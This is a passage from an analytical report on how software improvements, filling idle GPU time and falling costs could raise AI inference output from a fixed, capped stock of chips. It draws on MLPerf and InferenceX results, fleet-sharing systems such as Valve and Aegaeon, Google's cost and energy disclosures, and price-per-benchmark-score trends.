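| Test | September 2025 (v5.1) | April 2026 (v6.0) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
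| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

The cloud company Nebius achieved the 2.77× result. Nvidia attributes the DeepSeek gains to fewer, faster kernels and better balancing of new inputs across chips.

For both models, the gain was larger in the server scenario than offline. In September 2025, the latency limits reduced DeepSeek-R1's throughput by half, from 5,842 tokens per second offline to 2,907 in the server scenario. By April 2026, they reduced it by only 18%. The 2.77× server gain is therefore the product of a 1.68× gain in offline throughput and a 1.65× gain from losing less throughput to the latency limits.

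Better software has removed most of the throughput penalty for answering DeepSeek-R1 requests quickly, so a government would now save fewer chips by asking users to wait. With the September software, moving all requests from the server scenario to offline processing would have doubled throughput. Multiplying that doubling by the 2.77× software gain gives 5.6×, but the measured difference between the September server result and the April offline result is 3.4×.

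Low-latency work also gained the most on the GB200. Nvidia reports that updates to its TensorRT-LLM serving software made the chip up to 5× faster on this work within four months. Fewer of a country's chips benefit from such gains if most of its work can run in large batches.

Some software speeds up responses for each user at the expense of total output, which would be a poor trade for a country short of chips. TileRT, a program that merges all of decode into one continuously running kernel, gave a single user 340 tokens per second from GLM-5 on eight B200s. The best conventional result at 8-bit precision was 113.6, on the newer B300. But TileRT serves one request at a time, and each chip processed 160 tokens per second. A conventional GB300 setup with 4-bit numbers processed about 240 per chip while giving each user 154 tokens per second.

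### Gains measured from a weak start

The September 2025 results were the GB300's first in MLPerf, so the 2.77× gain is partly due to the software being still unfinished then. The same is true of most of the large multipliers from InferenceX.

On the B200, for example, throughput for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens per second per chip, at 100 tokens per second per user, after Nvidia's engineers added speculative decoding. Nvidia acknowledges that throughput was substantially lower at the model's launch than later. The comparison also holds speed per user constant, which enlarges the gain, as it did in Reflection's quantization tests.

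Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect with DeepSeek-R1 on the GB200. Multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding built into the model, raised throughput by up to 2 to 3× at 70 to 140 tokens per second per user. They add that most leading AI companies and large providers of DeepSeek models had already enabled it.

The exact size of these gains is also uncertain. A draft model can guess random or synthetic text unusually well or badly, which changes how many drafted tokens the large model accepts. Quilici and colleagues describe this as a shortcoming of SemiAnalysis's earlier method.

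*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports the largest multiplier, a 100× improvement in 26 days. A gain that large must mean the launch software barely worked. Kimi K3 also had software problems at launch. The model is too big for one B200 server, so operators had to split its layers between servers, and at first vLLM couldn't use speculative decoding with the layers split this way. On AMD's MI355X, vLLM was unusable for long coding sessions during the first week.

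A sensible operator would keep the old model running for a few weeks rather than move a country's traffic to a new model in that state, so the 100× gain would never appear in the country's output. The right baseline for measuring slack is the software in production on the day the cap starts to bind.

Weak baselines are harder to spot when they affect only some speeds. When InferenceMAX launched in October 2025, Nvidia's engineers had tuned the 8-bit version of DeepSeek on the GB200 only for speeds around 30 tokens per second per user. Any later progress measured at 60 tokens per second would mostly reflect tuning that Nvidia had not yet done at launch.

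### Do the gains shrink as chips age?

The chips in a capped stock would get older, and gains in a chip's first six months are a poor guide to gains in its fifth year. There is little evidence on older chips, but most of it suggests smaller gains.

The next MLPerf round, v6.1, came out in September 2026. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software raised performance by up to 1.6× over v6.0, a figure that HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) repeats. The best gain in the previous six months had been 2.77×. Both figures are maximums, possibly from different tests, so the drop is at most weak evidence that software gains are slowing.

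On DeepSeek-R1, four GB300 racks produced 2,494,310 tokens per second offline in April 2026. A later Nvidia table lists 2,705,130 for the same number of chips, apparently in the same scenario. Some or all of this 8% gain may come from linking the racks better. The later result works out to 9,393 tokens per second per chip, still slightly below the 9,821 that a single rack reached in April. If these figures are representative, nearly all of the GB300's first-year gains on this test came in the first half of the year.

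The gain was even smaller on a B200 that was already tuned. Lambda tested a method it calls BLAZE on the same hardware as its closed-division entry. Throughput rose only 3.9%, from 15,560 to 16,167 tokens per second, but the longest waits for a first token fell by 31%.

The H100 is the main counterexample. Nvidia reported in April 2025 that the chip's throughput on Llama 2 70B had risen about 1.5× in a year, although the chip was already well past its launch. But MLCommons had introduced the test only a year earlier, so engineers were still learning to run it well, which may explain the gain better than the chip's age does.

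A long InferenceX series for one old model on one old chip could settle this, but SemiAnalysis retires models from active testing as newer ones replace them. For example, it had already dropped GLM-5.1 by August 2026. Few models stay in the benchmark long enough to show what happens to a chip in its fourth or fifth year.

Old chips have a different problem with new models, which engineers tune for new chips first. Quilici and colleagues found that Hopper chips, the H100's generation, ran Kimi K3 poorly. They blame the model's size and also say that Nvidia and vLLM's maintainers hadn't focused on tuning it for Hopper, which needs its own kernels.

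The gap between generations is larger than the chips' arithmetic speeds suggest. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100*, at 45 tokens per second per user the B200 processes 5,215 tokens per second and the H100 processes 739, a ratio of 7.1×. At 71 tokens per second per user, the ratio is 10×. The B200's peak speed with 4-bit numbers is only about 4.6 times the H100's with 8-bit numbers. Memory probably explains much of the remaining difference, but some may come from neglected H100 software, which engineers could still improve.

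An old chip's fixed memory limits how much software can increase its output. The H200 can serve DeepSeek V4 to a few users at a competitive cost, but it runs out of room for caches as the number of users grows. Operators can move the caches to ordinary memory, but in these tests the waits then became unreasonably long. Old chips can still benefit from smaller software improvements. For example, new routing rules for Nvidia's Dynamo software raised completed output on eight H200s by 8.26%.

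The H100's gain of 1.5× a year looks like an optimistic planning figure for chips that have been in service for a year or more. The GB300's gain of 2.77× in six months came around the chip's launch and is very unlikely to repeat.

### Replaying coding sessions

All the series so far use single requests, mostly of fixed or moderate length. By 2026, coding agents were producing a large share of real traffic, and SemiAnalysis released AgentX in August of that year to replay their sessions. Quilici and colleagues built it in four steps:

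1. SemiAnalysis employees sent their coding agents' requests through a recording program. It captured over 8,000 sessions with 610 billion tokens, which cost more than $3 million. The 393 sessions in the public test come from this collection.
2. To protect private text, the researchers replaced every block of 64 tokens with a code. Matching openings get matching codes, so the test keeps the pattern of reuse without the content.
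3. During a test, a replay program fills the blocks with synthetic text and keeps a set number of sessions running. It reproduces the recorded pauses, which have a median of 3.84 seconds, and the helper agents that 44% of sessions started.
4. Each session begins partway through, so that some of its text is already in the cache. After a warm-up, the researchers measure performance for an hour.

They also set the number of drafted tokens that speculative decoding accepts to averages from separate coding tasks, which removes the distortion from synthetic text.

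The median request in the recordings has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, while the fixed-length tests use at most 8,192 input tokens. Much of the work therefore falls outside the calculations that those tests measure. At every turn, the software has to find the session's cache, send the request to the right chip, and convert the text to tokens again. TensorRT-LLM's engineers cut the average time for that conversion from 185.1 to 11.3 milliseconds by processing only the changed end of the text, an improvement that would not appear in a test that sends each prompt once.

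A gain on one kind of test may not show up on the other. A faster arithmetic routine for AMD chips raised throughput by 2.3% on fixed-length requests, but on coding sessions, variation in caching and scheduling hid the improvement. An AMD feature that saves the state of a session had the opposite problem. Its first version cut throughput by 17.5% on traffic that never reused the saved state, a loss AMD's engineers avoided by saving less often.

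After the workload changed, engineers also found new inefficiencies to remove on existing chips. Handling cache lookups in groups raised the median output throughput of Nvidia's routing software by 22.2% with 512 sessions. With AMD's software, a new way of splitting long inputs between chips doubled the output of GLM-5.2 under heavy load and cut the median wait for a first token from 28.6 to 8.7 seconds.

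These gains suggest that software progress on a fixed stock might not simply slow over time, because each new kind of work could bring further improvements. But engineers had designed much of this software for single requests, so some of the gains only recovered throughput lost in the shift to agents. A country would see its throughput fall before these improvements raised it again.

AgentX is also too new to show how long such gains last, and its rankings change quickly. Before August 21, 2026, the MI355X with SGLang matched the B200 with vLLM on performance per dollar for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Updates to vLLM then put the B200 ahead. MLCommons now also tests agents with growing conversation histories, in its MLPerf Endpoints suite. The results Nvidia (2026) published in November are from the first round, so they can't be compared with earlier ones.

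### Who takes part, and under what load

Nearly all the comparisons between MLPerf rounds use Nvidia's chips. taekim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google submitted no TPU to v5.1 and did not submit its newest TPU to v6.0, and that AMD had not yet submitted results for DeepSeek-R1. AMD joined that test in v6.1, with a cluster of 512 MI355Xs. The results provide very little evidence of how much a country with mostly TPUs or Chinese chips could gain.

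Companies also choose which systems and scenarios to enter. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel each present the numbers that suit them best, so their results are only partly comparable. A company comparing two of its own entries avoids some of these problems, but it can still advertise the test that improved most. Nvidia put its 2.77× gain (rounded down to 2.7×) in the headline rather than the 1.21× gain from the same table.

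Benchmark specialists can spend weeks on one model and one machine, while a university or small company usually installs standard software and changes few settings. Its chips may perform far below the benchmark results, so it could gain more than the published multipliers by catching up, but only if it can get the engineers or a ready-made configuration. InferenceX probably reflects these operators' experience better than MLPerf does, because SemiAnalysis mainly tests public software with published settings. SemiAnalysis warns that companies often submit software built specially for a benchmark.

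The load in these tests is much steadier than real demand. InferenceX keeps a fixed number of requests or sessions running. Lambda's MLPerf test averaged 12 requests per second from start to finish. AgentX includes short bursts when an agent starts several helpers, but it does not simulate nights, weekends or sudden drops in users. The multipliers therefore apply only to tokens per busy chip-hour.

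## Idle time measured in working chip fleets

A working service, unlike a benchmark, has quiet hours, and its operator keeps some chips free on purpose. If operators could fill this idle time, the same chips would serve more requests without running faster.

### Four meanings of utilization

Published utilization figures for GPU fleets range from 5% to well over half, partly because the word covers several measures.

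| Measure | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated time | Time a job or service has the chip reserved | The job may never start |
| Active time | Time the chip is computing | Batches may be nearly empty |
| Memory occupied | Share of memory holding weights, caches or other data | A loaded model may get no requests |
| Arithmetic relative to peak | Operations done as a share of the chip's maximum | Decode scores low even on a well-run chip |

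The time GPUs are allocated to jobs can greatly overstate the time they spend on useful work. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, analyzed 40 million job records that Alibaba released from one of its clusters. In 52.7% of the records, the job got a machine with enough GPUs but never became ready to compute. This share can't be converted into idle hours, because a job that fails within a minute counts as much as one that holds eight chips for a week.

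Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, logged 756 Nvidia GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days. In jobs lasting at least two hours, the GPUs were computing for 61% of the time that the jobs held them. Another 15% of the time fell in stretches of five seconds or more when a program was loaded but did almost nothing. For the remaining 24%, no program was loaded, for instance because the job was still downloading a model. Filling all of this idle time would yield at most 1.6× as much work. Lei and colleagues warn that their cluster, which mixes training, experiments and serving, does not represent industry fleets.

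Memory figures are harder to interpret. *Harvest* (Gopal and Kaffes, 2026) cites average GPU memory use of 43% in a cloud provider's inference-only cluster and 42% at ByteDance. In a cluster used to develop language models, half the GPUs had more than 75% of their memory in use. Free memory could hold more KV caches and so allow larger batches, but only if requests are waiting. A chip with full memory may also be idle, because a model's weights take up the same space whether or not it is serving requests.

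The fourth measure, arithmetic performed relative to peak, mostly reflects how many tokens a chip serves per busy hour. Operators raise it by increasing the batch size rather than the number of busy hours.

Broad averages seldom separate these measures. Zhang and Liao quote a survey that puts GPU utilization at 25 to 50% in production clusters at Alibaba, SenseTime, Microsoft and other organizations. They also quote Cast AI's average of 5% across more than 23,000 business clusters. Cast AI sells software for cutting cloud costs, so it benefits from reporting a low figure. Neither number is specific to language model inference, and it would be badly wrong to multiply a country's capacity by 20 because its chips are "5% utilized".

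### Why live services need spare chips

Users of a live service expect quick answers, but their requests come in bursts. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Global Simulation-Guided Dynamic Operator Scheduling for Efficient Multi-Tenant Model Serving*, studied two weeks of requests to a company's AI coding service. On the four days they examined closely, demand peaked from 8:00 to 12:30, from 14:00 to 18:00 and from 19:00 to midnight. Besides the overnight lull, there were much shorter gaps. When the researchers replayed the requests on one small GPU running Llama 3 8B, it was busy 64% of the time. Among gaps shorter than 20 seconds, the median was 2.6 seconds and nine in ten were under 11 seconds. The 64% figure depends on the chip and model they chose, so it doesn't measure the company's utilization. But these gaps are too short for an operator to shut down one service and start another,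 which usually takes minutes.

Different chips are rarely idle at the same time. When the four days of requests were replayed on four copies of the model, at most 20% of the idle time overlapped. A large model spread over several chips needs all of them at once, so it could use only a small part of this idle time.

Reserved capacity doesn't always cover bursts in demand, even for popular models. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 270-billion-parameter model that Alibaba served on a cluster of more than 2,000 GPUs, where bursts sometimes exceeded the capacity reserved for the model. Giving idle chips to other work would make such overloads worse unless the operator could take the chips back almost immediately.

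Rarely used models also waste chips. A model can answer quickly only if its weights are already in accelerator memory, so operators often give each model its own chips. In the Alibaba marketplace that Xiang and colleagues studied, 94% of the 779 models received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of the 30,000 GPUs. *Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models at the inference company Novita AI were idle more than 70% of the time on average. Across four sets of request records, 23 to 50% of models were active at any moment, and the mix of active models changed at least 54 times an hour.

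### Deferrable work in the gaps

Some work can wait for these gaps, such as processing a large set of documents. Tencent and Peking University developed Valve, which runs such jobs on the same GPUs as live services. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Valve*, describe how it shares a chip:

1. The deferrable job runs while the live service has no requests.
2. When a live request arrives, Valve closes the channel through which the deferrable job sends work to the GPU. The GPU saves the job's state and stops within a millisecond, even in the middle of a calculation.
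3. If the live service needs more memory, Valve takes some of the deferrable job's KV cache. The job later recomputes whatever it lost.
4. The job resumes only after the live service has been quiet for twice the longest pause between its decode steps. Each live request therefore interrupts the job at most once.

The researchers replayed ten pairs of production workloads in a test cluster. Sharing increased the wait for a live service's first token by less than 5% and its time per output token by less than 2%.

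Tencent has installed Valve on 8,054 GPUs (8,045 in another part of the paper). Over one week, it raised utilization by an average of 34.6%. That figure is in percentage points, because the paper defines the gain as the share of time GPUs spend running deferrable work. If live services kept the chips busy 40% of the time, a gain of 34.6 points would bring the total to about 75%, whereas a relative increase of 34.6% would bring it to only 54%.

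In that borrowed time, the deferrable jobs did as much work as 2,170 dedicated GPUs, which is the saving Tencent reports. Since 34.6% of 8,054 GPUs is about 2,790, a borrowed hour did roughly 78% as much work as a dedicated one. Interruptions and limited memory probably explain the difference. The overall gain is about 1.27× compared with a fleet that reserves all its GPUs for live services.

This is the strongest evidence for filling idle hours, because it comes from thousands of chips doing real work. Valve also needs only one changed line in the GPU driver and about 20 lines in the serving software. It works less well for jobs that need several chips, because it places them only on GPUs whose busy periods overlap by at least 95%. In Tencent's records, 32% of live services had GPUs whose busy periods only partly coincided.

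### Putting idle models to sleep

Valve shares each chip's memory between the live service and the deferrable job, which is difficult when both models are large. Ant Group's ModelLess gives the deferrable job whole groups of chips instead. Once a live service has had no requests for a set time, ModelLess frees the accelerator memory used by the service's model and keeps the weights in the server's ordinary memory. The deferrable job then uses the chips until the next live request arrives.

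Putting an idle model to sleep works only if it can wake quickly. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured wake-ups of 2.9 to 4.4 seconds for the large model GLM-5.2 on eight Nvidia H20 GPUs. A cold start, in which the server launches the model from scratch, took 244 to 277 seconds.

A simulation of the system used a week of real request times from 223 services on 1,100 H20s to estimate how much GPU time operators could lend. The sample included only services that received at most one request every 20 seconds on a reference day, although some became busier later. If every service slept after 60 idle seconds and took 5 seconds to wake, operators could lend about 38% of GPU time, equivalent to 417 GPUs. Choosing the best idle period for each service raised this to 46%, or 507 GPUs. Both figures exclude the time the borrowing job needs to load and leave.

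With a 240-second cold start, less than 8% was available. That result uses the best idle period for each service and ignores the borrower's loading time, so the comparable figure for a 5-second wake-up is 47.7%, not 38%. The table shows how the share of GPU-time operators could lend depends on the service's commitments to its users. The researchers assumed the 60-second recovery rather than measuring it.

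| What each service must achieve | 5-second wake-up | 60-second recovery | 240-second cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half of requests delayed, and at most 0.5% timing out after 90 seconds | 47.7% | 42.5% | 7.8% |
| Average wait for the first token rises by less than 2 seconds | 46.5% | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| At most 10% of requests delayed | 34.0% | 24.8% | 19.4% |
| At most 1% of requests delayed | 14.9% | 11.2% | 8.3% |

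Faster wake-ups aren't enough to meet a very strict response-time guarantee, because a service that gets a request only every few minutes is asleep when nearly every request arrives. The delays therefore fall on a few groups of users. With a 120-second idle period, only 0.1% of all requests had to wait for a wake-up, but in about a tenth of the services most requests did.

The borrowing job also has to cope with frequent interruptions. With the 60-second rule, 59% of the idle GPU-time came in stretches longer than an hour, but half of the stretches lasted about a minute or less. Each chip went back to its owner about 99 times a day. A borrowing job that had to restart its requests each time would waste much of what it gained.

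ModelLess can instead save a half-finished request and resume it later. Pausing and resuming a request with 128,000 tokens of context took 6 seconds, while recomputing the context took 62. In two four-hour tests on one eight-GPU server, the borrowing job produced 22% more tokens per GPU-hour it held when it paused requests than when it restarted them. The live service's median wait for a first token stayed below 0.2 seconds, but about 12% of its requests waited more than 2 seconds, and the slowest 1% waited over 10. The saved weights and caches took up about 1.5 of the server's 2 terabytes of ordinary memory.

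Shi and colleagues call their fleet estimate an upper bound for several reasons:

- They assumed that all copies of a service's model are idle together.
- They ignored whether the free chips sit in the same server, which a large borrowing model needs.
- They assumed an unlimited supply of deferrable work.
- For the higher figures, they chose each service's idle period after seeing the week's traffic.

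The simulation also counts a service as idle once requests stop arriving, even if it is still writing a long answer.

These figures exclude services that had no real traffic in either of the two weeks studied, which held about 3,000 of the roughly 4,000 GPUs used by the selected services. Ant keeps these services running for later tests and in case it needs to return to an earlier version. Automatic health checks wake the models, so an operator would have to answer the checks some other way before lending the chips. During a severe shortage, a company could switch off many of these services. The researchers set out to find rarely used services, so the three-quarters share doesn't apply to Ant's whole fleet.

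### Many models on fewer chips

Operators can also save chips by letting several live models take turns on them, which doesn't require any deferrable work. How many models can share a chip depends on how many are busy at once. Xiang and colleagues give a formula for requests that arrive at random:

**busy models = number of models × (1 − e^(−requests per second per model × seconds per request))**

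In one example, each model gets a request about every 27 seconds and takes 17 seconds to answer it. Nearly half of the models are therefore busy at any moment, even though each gets very little traffic. A system that switches models only after finishing an answer needs a separate GPU for each busy model, so it can fit only about two models per GPU.

Aegaeon, which Alibaba built with Peking University, switches between models in the middle of answers. It saves one model's KV cache, loads another model, generates some of that model's tokens, and then returns to the first. If it returns soon enough, the user is still reading text that has already arrived. In tests with 70 mostly small models, ten GPUs handled all the decoding, or seven models per GPU. Another six GPUs did the prefill, so the system served 4.4 models per GPU overall.

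The tests of Aegaeon allowed 10 seconds for the first token and 0.1 seconds for each later one. When the researchers cut these limits to 2 seconds and 0.02 seconds, Aegaeon did no better than an older system that keeps two models in a GPU's memory. Pooling, like sleep, saves the most chips when users accept slower service.

In production, Aegaeon cut the number of H20 GPUs needed for 47 models from 1,192 to 213, an 82% reduction. GPU utilization rose to 48.1%, from averages of 13.3% on the least loaded copy and 33.9% on the most loaded. Alibaba Cloud (2025) said it had deployed the system's core technologies in Model Studio, its marketplace for models.

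Some of the saving must have come from the original deployment having unusually many GPUs for its models. Of the 47 models, 28 run on one GPU each and 19 on four, so a single copy of every model would need only 104 GPUs. The original deployment had more than 11 times as many. Operators need spare copies for bursts in demand and breakdowns, and pooling lets many models share spare GPUs, but a company that had kept fewer copies would save much less.

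Total busy time also fell, from the equivalent of at least 159 GPUs running full time before pooling (13.3% of 1,192) to about 102 afterward (48.1% of 213). Traffic may have changed between the measurements, but a likely explanation is that requests once spread over many model copies now share larger batches. Multiplying Aegaeon's 5.6× reduction in GPUs by a separate gain from batching would probably count part of the batching gain twice.

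The effect across Alibaba's whole marketplace is much smaller than 82%, because rarely used models held only 17.7% of the GPUs. If pooling freed 82% of those, it would release 14.5% of the fleet, and the popular models would have about 1.18× as many chips as before.

*Prism* reports large gains from a system that moves memory between models on the same GPUs as demand shifts. Yu and colleagues sent copies of the same live traffic to two identical clusters, one with Prism and one without. The cluster with Prism had 3.89× the throughput per GPU at one large technology company and 2.86× the revenue per GPU at an inference provider. Because both clusters received the same requests, these gaps are hard to explain unless the one without Prism was failing to serve some of them. The companies are also unnamed, so these multipliers are weaker evidence than Tencent's. However, Prism's memory-sharing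 software is deployed on more than 10,000 GPUs.

### From one fleet to a country

None of these fleets resembles a whole country's stock. Ant's sample contains only rarely used services, and Alibaba's 47 models averaged about one request every 27 seconds. If 17.7% of a country's chips served rarely used models, as in Alibaba's marketplace, lending 38% of those chips' time would free less than 7% of the stock. Tencent's cluster is a better guide because it handles both live and deferrable inference at scale, but Tencent may have started with the services that had the most idle time to fill.

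The fleets also belong to Chinese companies and smaller inference providers, not to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A company that serves a few very popular models has less to gain from pooling, and its demand varies less over the day because its users are spread across time zones. A capped country that served only its own population would have less demand at night, so its chips would all tend to be idle at the same time.

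Chips used for training need separate treatment because moving them to inference is a choice about priorities rather than an efficiency gain. The move could add a great deal of inference capacity, but the country would give up training to get it.

The gain from lending is also limited by how much work can wait. Suppose a country has 10,000 chips, with 8,000 reserved for live services and 2,000 for deferrable work. If the live chips could take on 27% more chips' worth of work, as at Tencent, they would have room for about 2,160 chips' worth. All the deferrable work could move to them, freeing its 2,000 chips for live services. Live capacity would rise by a quarter, from 8,000 chips to 10,000.

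If the deferrable work had occupied only 500 of the 10,000 chips, moving it would raise live capacity by about 5%, from 9,500 to 10,000. The remaining idle time could run new overnight jobs, but it wouldn't help anyone who needs an answer at the busiest hour. To get more from that idle time, operators would have to persuade some live users to wait, for example with lower prices at night, or ration requests at peak hours.

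A ban on training could make idle time harder to fill. One of the deferrable jobs ModelLess is designed for is generating answers for reinforcement learning, and much of that work would disappear under a treaty like MIRI's. The ban would free the chips that had been doing this work, but it would also leave less deferrable work to run at night.

The idle share would also shrink as demand approached the cap, because growing live traffic would fill some of the quiet hours without any new software. That would leave less idle time for deferrable work. A gain of about 1.27× therefore seems a reasonable estimate for a large mixed fleet that doesn't yet share its chips and has plenty of deferrable work. An operator that already uses a system like Valve has already achieved most of that gain.

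## What operators' costs and market prices show

An operator's cost per answer reflects every kind of efficiency gain at once, so using cost records avoids multiplying together gains that overlap. But costs also fall when an operator buys better or cheaper chips, which a capped country couldn't do freely. Market prices have the same drawback, and sellers can also cut them by accepting less profit.

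### Google's cost per answer

Google cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% over 2025, chief executive Sundar Pichai reported on the *Q4 earnings call*. The same money therefore serves 4.5× as many units. Pichai credited improvements to models, efficiency and utilization, but he didn't say what a unit is. If it is a token, the gain per answer could be smaller, because newer models often write more tokens per answer.

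Google has reported similar falls in cost for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. Google (2024) said that the machine cost of an AI Overviews query had fallen by more than 90% in 18 months, even though the model had doubled in size. On the Q1 2026 earnings call, Pichai (2026) reported a cost cut of more than 30% since both features switched to Gemini 3.

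| What Google measured | Period | Fall in cost | Equivalent gain | Did Google credit hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, per query | 18 months up to 2024 | Over 90% | Over 10×, or 4.6× a year | Yes |
| Gemini, per unit | 2025 | 78% | 4.5× | Not explicitly |
| AI responses in Search | From the switch to Gemini 3 until spring 2026 | Over 30% | Over 1.4× | Yes |

Pichai reported the 30% cut only about three months after AI Overviews switched to Gemini 3. Engineers often find their biggest savings soon after a launch, as they did with the GB300, so savings may not continue at this pace. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) said that an AI Mode response cost less than at any time since the feature's launch, but he gave no figure.

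New chips could explain a good part of the 4.5×. In the same remarks, Pichai mentioned Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, and Google was spending heavily on new data centers. Google's next inference chip, the TPU 8i, gives 80% better performance per dollar than its predecessor. If a step of that size had reached Google's whole fleet during 2025, hardware would account for 1.8× and everything else for 2.5× (4.5 ÷ 1.8). Google can't have replaced all its chips in one year, so the gain on a fixed stock of chips would probably have been between 2.5× and 4.5×.

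The same arithmetic makes the 30% cut hard to interpret. Moving from the previous TPU to the TPU 8i would alone lower costs by 44%. Google had only just announced the chip, so it probably contributed little to the cut, but other hardware changes could have produced some of the saving.

A cost per unit also includes electricity, buildings and the price of the chips, so cheaper power would lower it without letting any chip serve more requests. The lower costs haven't left Google with spare chips. Pichai said in July that the company was still short of supply, and by the third quarter customers were sending its models more than four times as many tokens as a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

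### Energy per prompt

A Google study partly breaks down such gains, measuring electricity instead of money. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 33 times less than a year before. It attributes a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to better use of machines.

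These two factors multiply to 32×, which leaves almost none of the overall gain for new hardware or better serving software. Yet Elsworth and colleagues list Google's custom chips, speculative decoding and improved compilers among the likely causes. So the 23× "model" gain seems to include everything that lowers the energy a working machine uses per prompt, including newer TPUs. A country with a fixed stock of accelerators would not get the part that comes from newer TPUs, and the study doesn't include enough data to estimate how large that part is.

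The 33× figure is also misleading as a measure of capacity because of how Google calculates the median:

1. For each model behind the app, Google adds up the energy of all its machines, including idle ones, and the data center's overhead for things like cooling.
2. It divides the total by the number of prompts the model answered.
3. It ranks the models from the lowest energy per prompt to the highest.
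4. It counts prompts up the ranking until it reaches half of the day's total. The average energy of the model at that point is the "median prompt".

Median energy per prompt can change sharply when traffic moves between models. Suppose a service has a small model that uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and a large one that uses 5. If the small model handles 45% of prompts, the median is 5 watt-hours. If its share rises to 55%, the median falls 25-fold to 0.2. But the average falls only from 2.84 to 2.36 watt-hours, so the service could answer 1.2× as many prompts with the same energy.

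Google's real traffic may have shifted much less abruptly than this. Elsworth and colleagues sensibly chose the median, since a few prompts with very long answers or poorly used machines can distort an average. But those prompts occupy chips too, so a country planning its capacity needs the average. The difference between the two measures may help explain why median energy fell 33× while unit cost fell only 4.5×, although the two periods overlap by only five months.

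Elsworth and colleagues provide some evidence on chip time. Emissions from making the machines, combined with Google's small direct emissions, fell 36× per median prompt, which they attribute to fewer machine-hours per prompt. Chip time for the median prompt therefore fell about as much as energy did, and cleaner or cheaper electricity can't explain the result. But an hour on a newer TPU counts the same as an hour on an older one, so this figure also includes hardware progress.

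The 1.4× gain from utilization is close to Tencent's 1.27× from lending idle chips. Google doesn't appear to have much idle time left. Idle machines accounted for about 10% of the energy per prompt, although their share of machine time is probably higher because idle chips draw less power. Differences between data centers suggest somewhat more room for improvement. In the most efficient tenth of Google's data centers, accelerators used 0.10 watt-hours per prompt, compared with 0.14 across the fleet. Matching that figure across the fleet would cut accelerator energy per prompt by a factor of 1.4, provided those data centers use less energy because they are busier and not because they have newer chips.

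Other companies have published much less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but he gave no method, and no earlier figure from which to work out how fast efficiency improved.

### Prices at a fixed benchmark score

Market prices cover many more companies than Google's disclosures do. They also let researchers hold quality roughly constant by comparing the cost of reaching the same benchmark score at different dates. Gundlach and colleagues made the most careful estimate of this kind, in a paper they revised in March 2026.

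They collected old versions of Artificial Analysis's price pages from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and took the lowest price available for each model. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks. Multiplying the number of tokens by the price per token gives the cost of running the whole benchmark, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run if its answers are very long.

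They then fitted this equation to each benchmark separately:

**log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × years**

The logit of a score is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain, so going from 90% to 95% counts nearly four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. The cost of a given score is multiplied by e^*c* each year. If *c* is −1.67, the cost after a year is 19% of what it was, a 5.3× reduction.

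For their main estimates, Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost, best-value models | 90% interval | Annual fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3× | 2.4 to 11.5× | 3.8× |
| Competition math (AIME) | 11.7× | 5.3 to 25.9× | 7.0× |
| Software problems from real projects (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7× | 0.7 to 32× | 1.6× |

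Gundlach and colleagues summarize these results as 5 to 10× a year. The software estimate is very weak because it uses only 13 data points. Its interval extends below 1, so costs may have risen. This is unfortunate because programming agents were producing much of the traffic by 2026.

The best-value estimates apply to an operator who promptly switches to the cheapest model that can do the job. An operator who keeps a favorite model, or chooses one for its speed or writing style, would gain less.

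### Taking out competition and cheaper chips

A capped country would gain nothing from sellers accepting lower profits, since that only changes who pays for the chips. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models whose weights anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep each company's price close to its costs. Prices for open models on the best-value list fell 4.6× per year on science and 4.7× on math.

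Next, they divided these figures by the annual improvement in chips' performance per dollar, which they took to be 1.43×, assuming the price of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year. This leaves a gain of about 3× a year on both benchmarks. The table splits each benchmark's total into factors that multiply together.

| | Science | Math |
|---|---|---|
| Total annual fall in cost | 5.3× | 11.7× |
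| Competition (total ÷ open models only) | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper computing | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Remaining gain, from models and software | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The hardware correction may be slightly too large. It uses a factor of 1.43, but the title of the Epoch AI analysis that Gundlach and colleagues cite for it gives the rate as a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3. With 1.3, the remaining gain would be about 3.5× on science and 3.6× on math. The difference is small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

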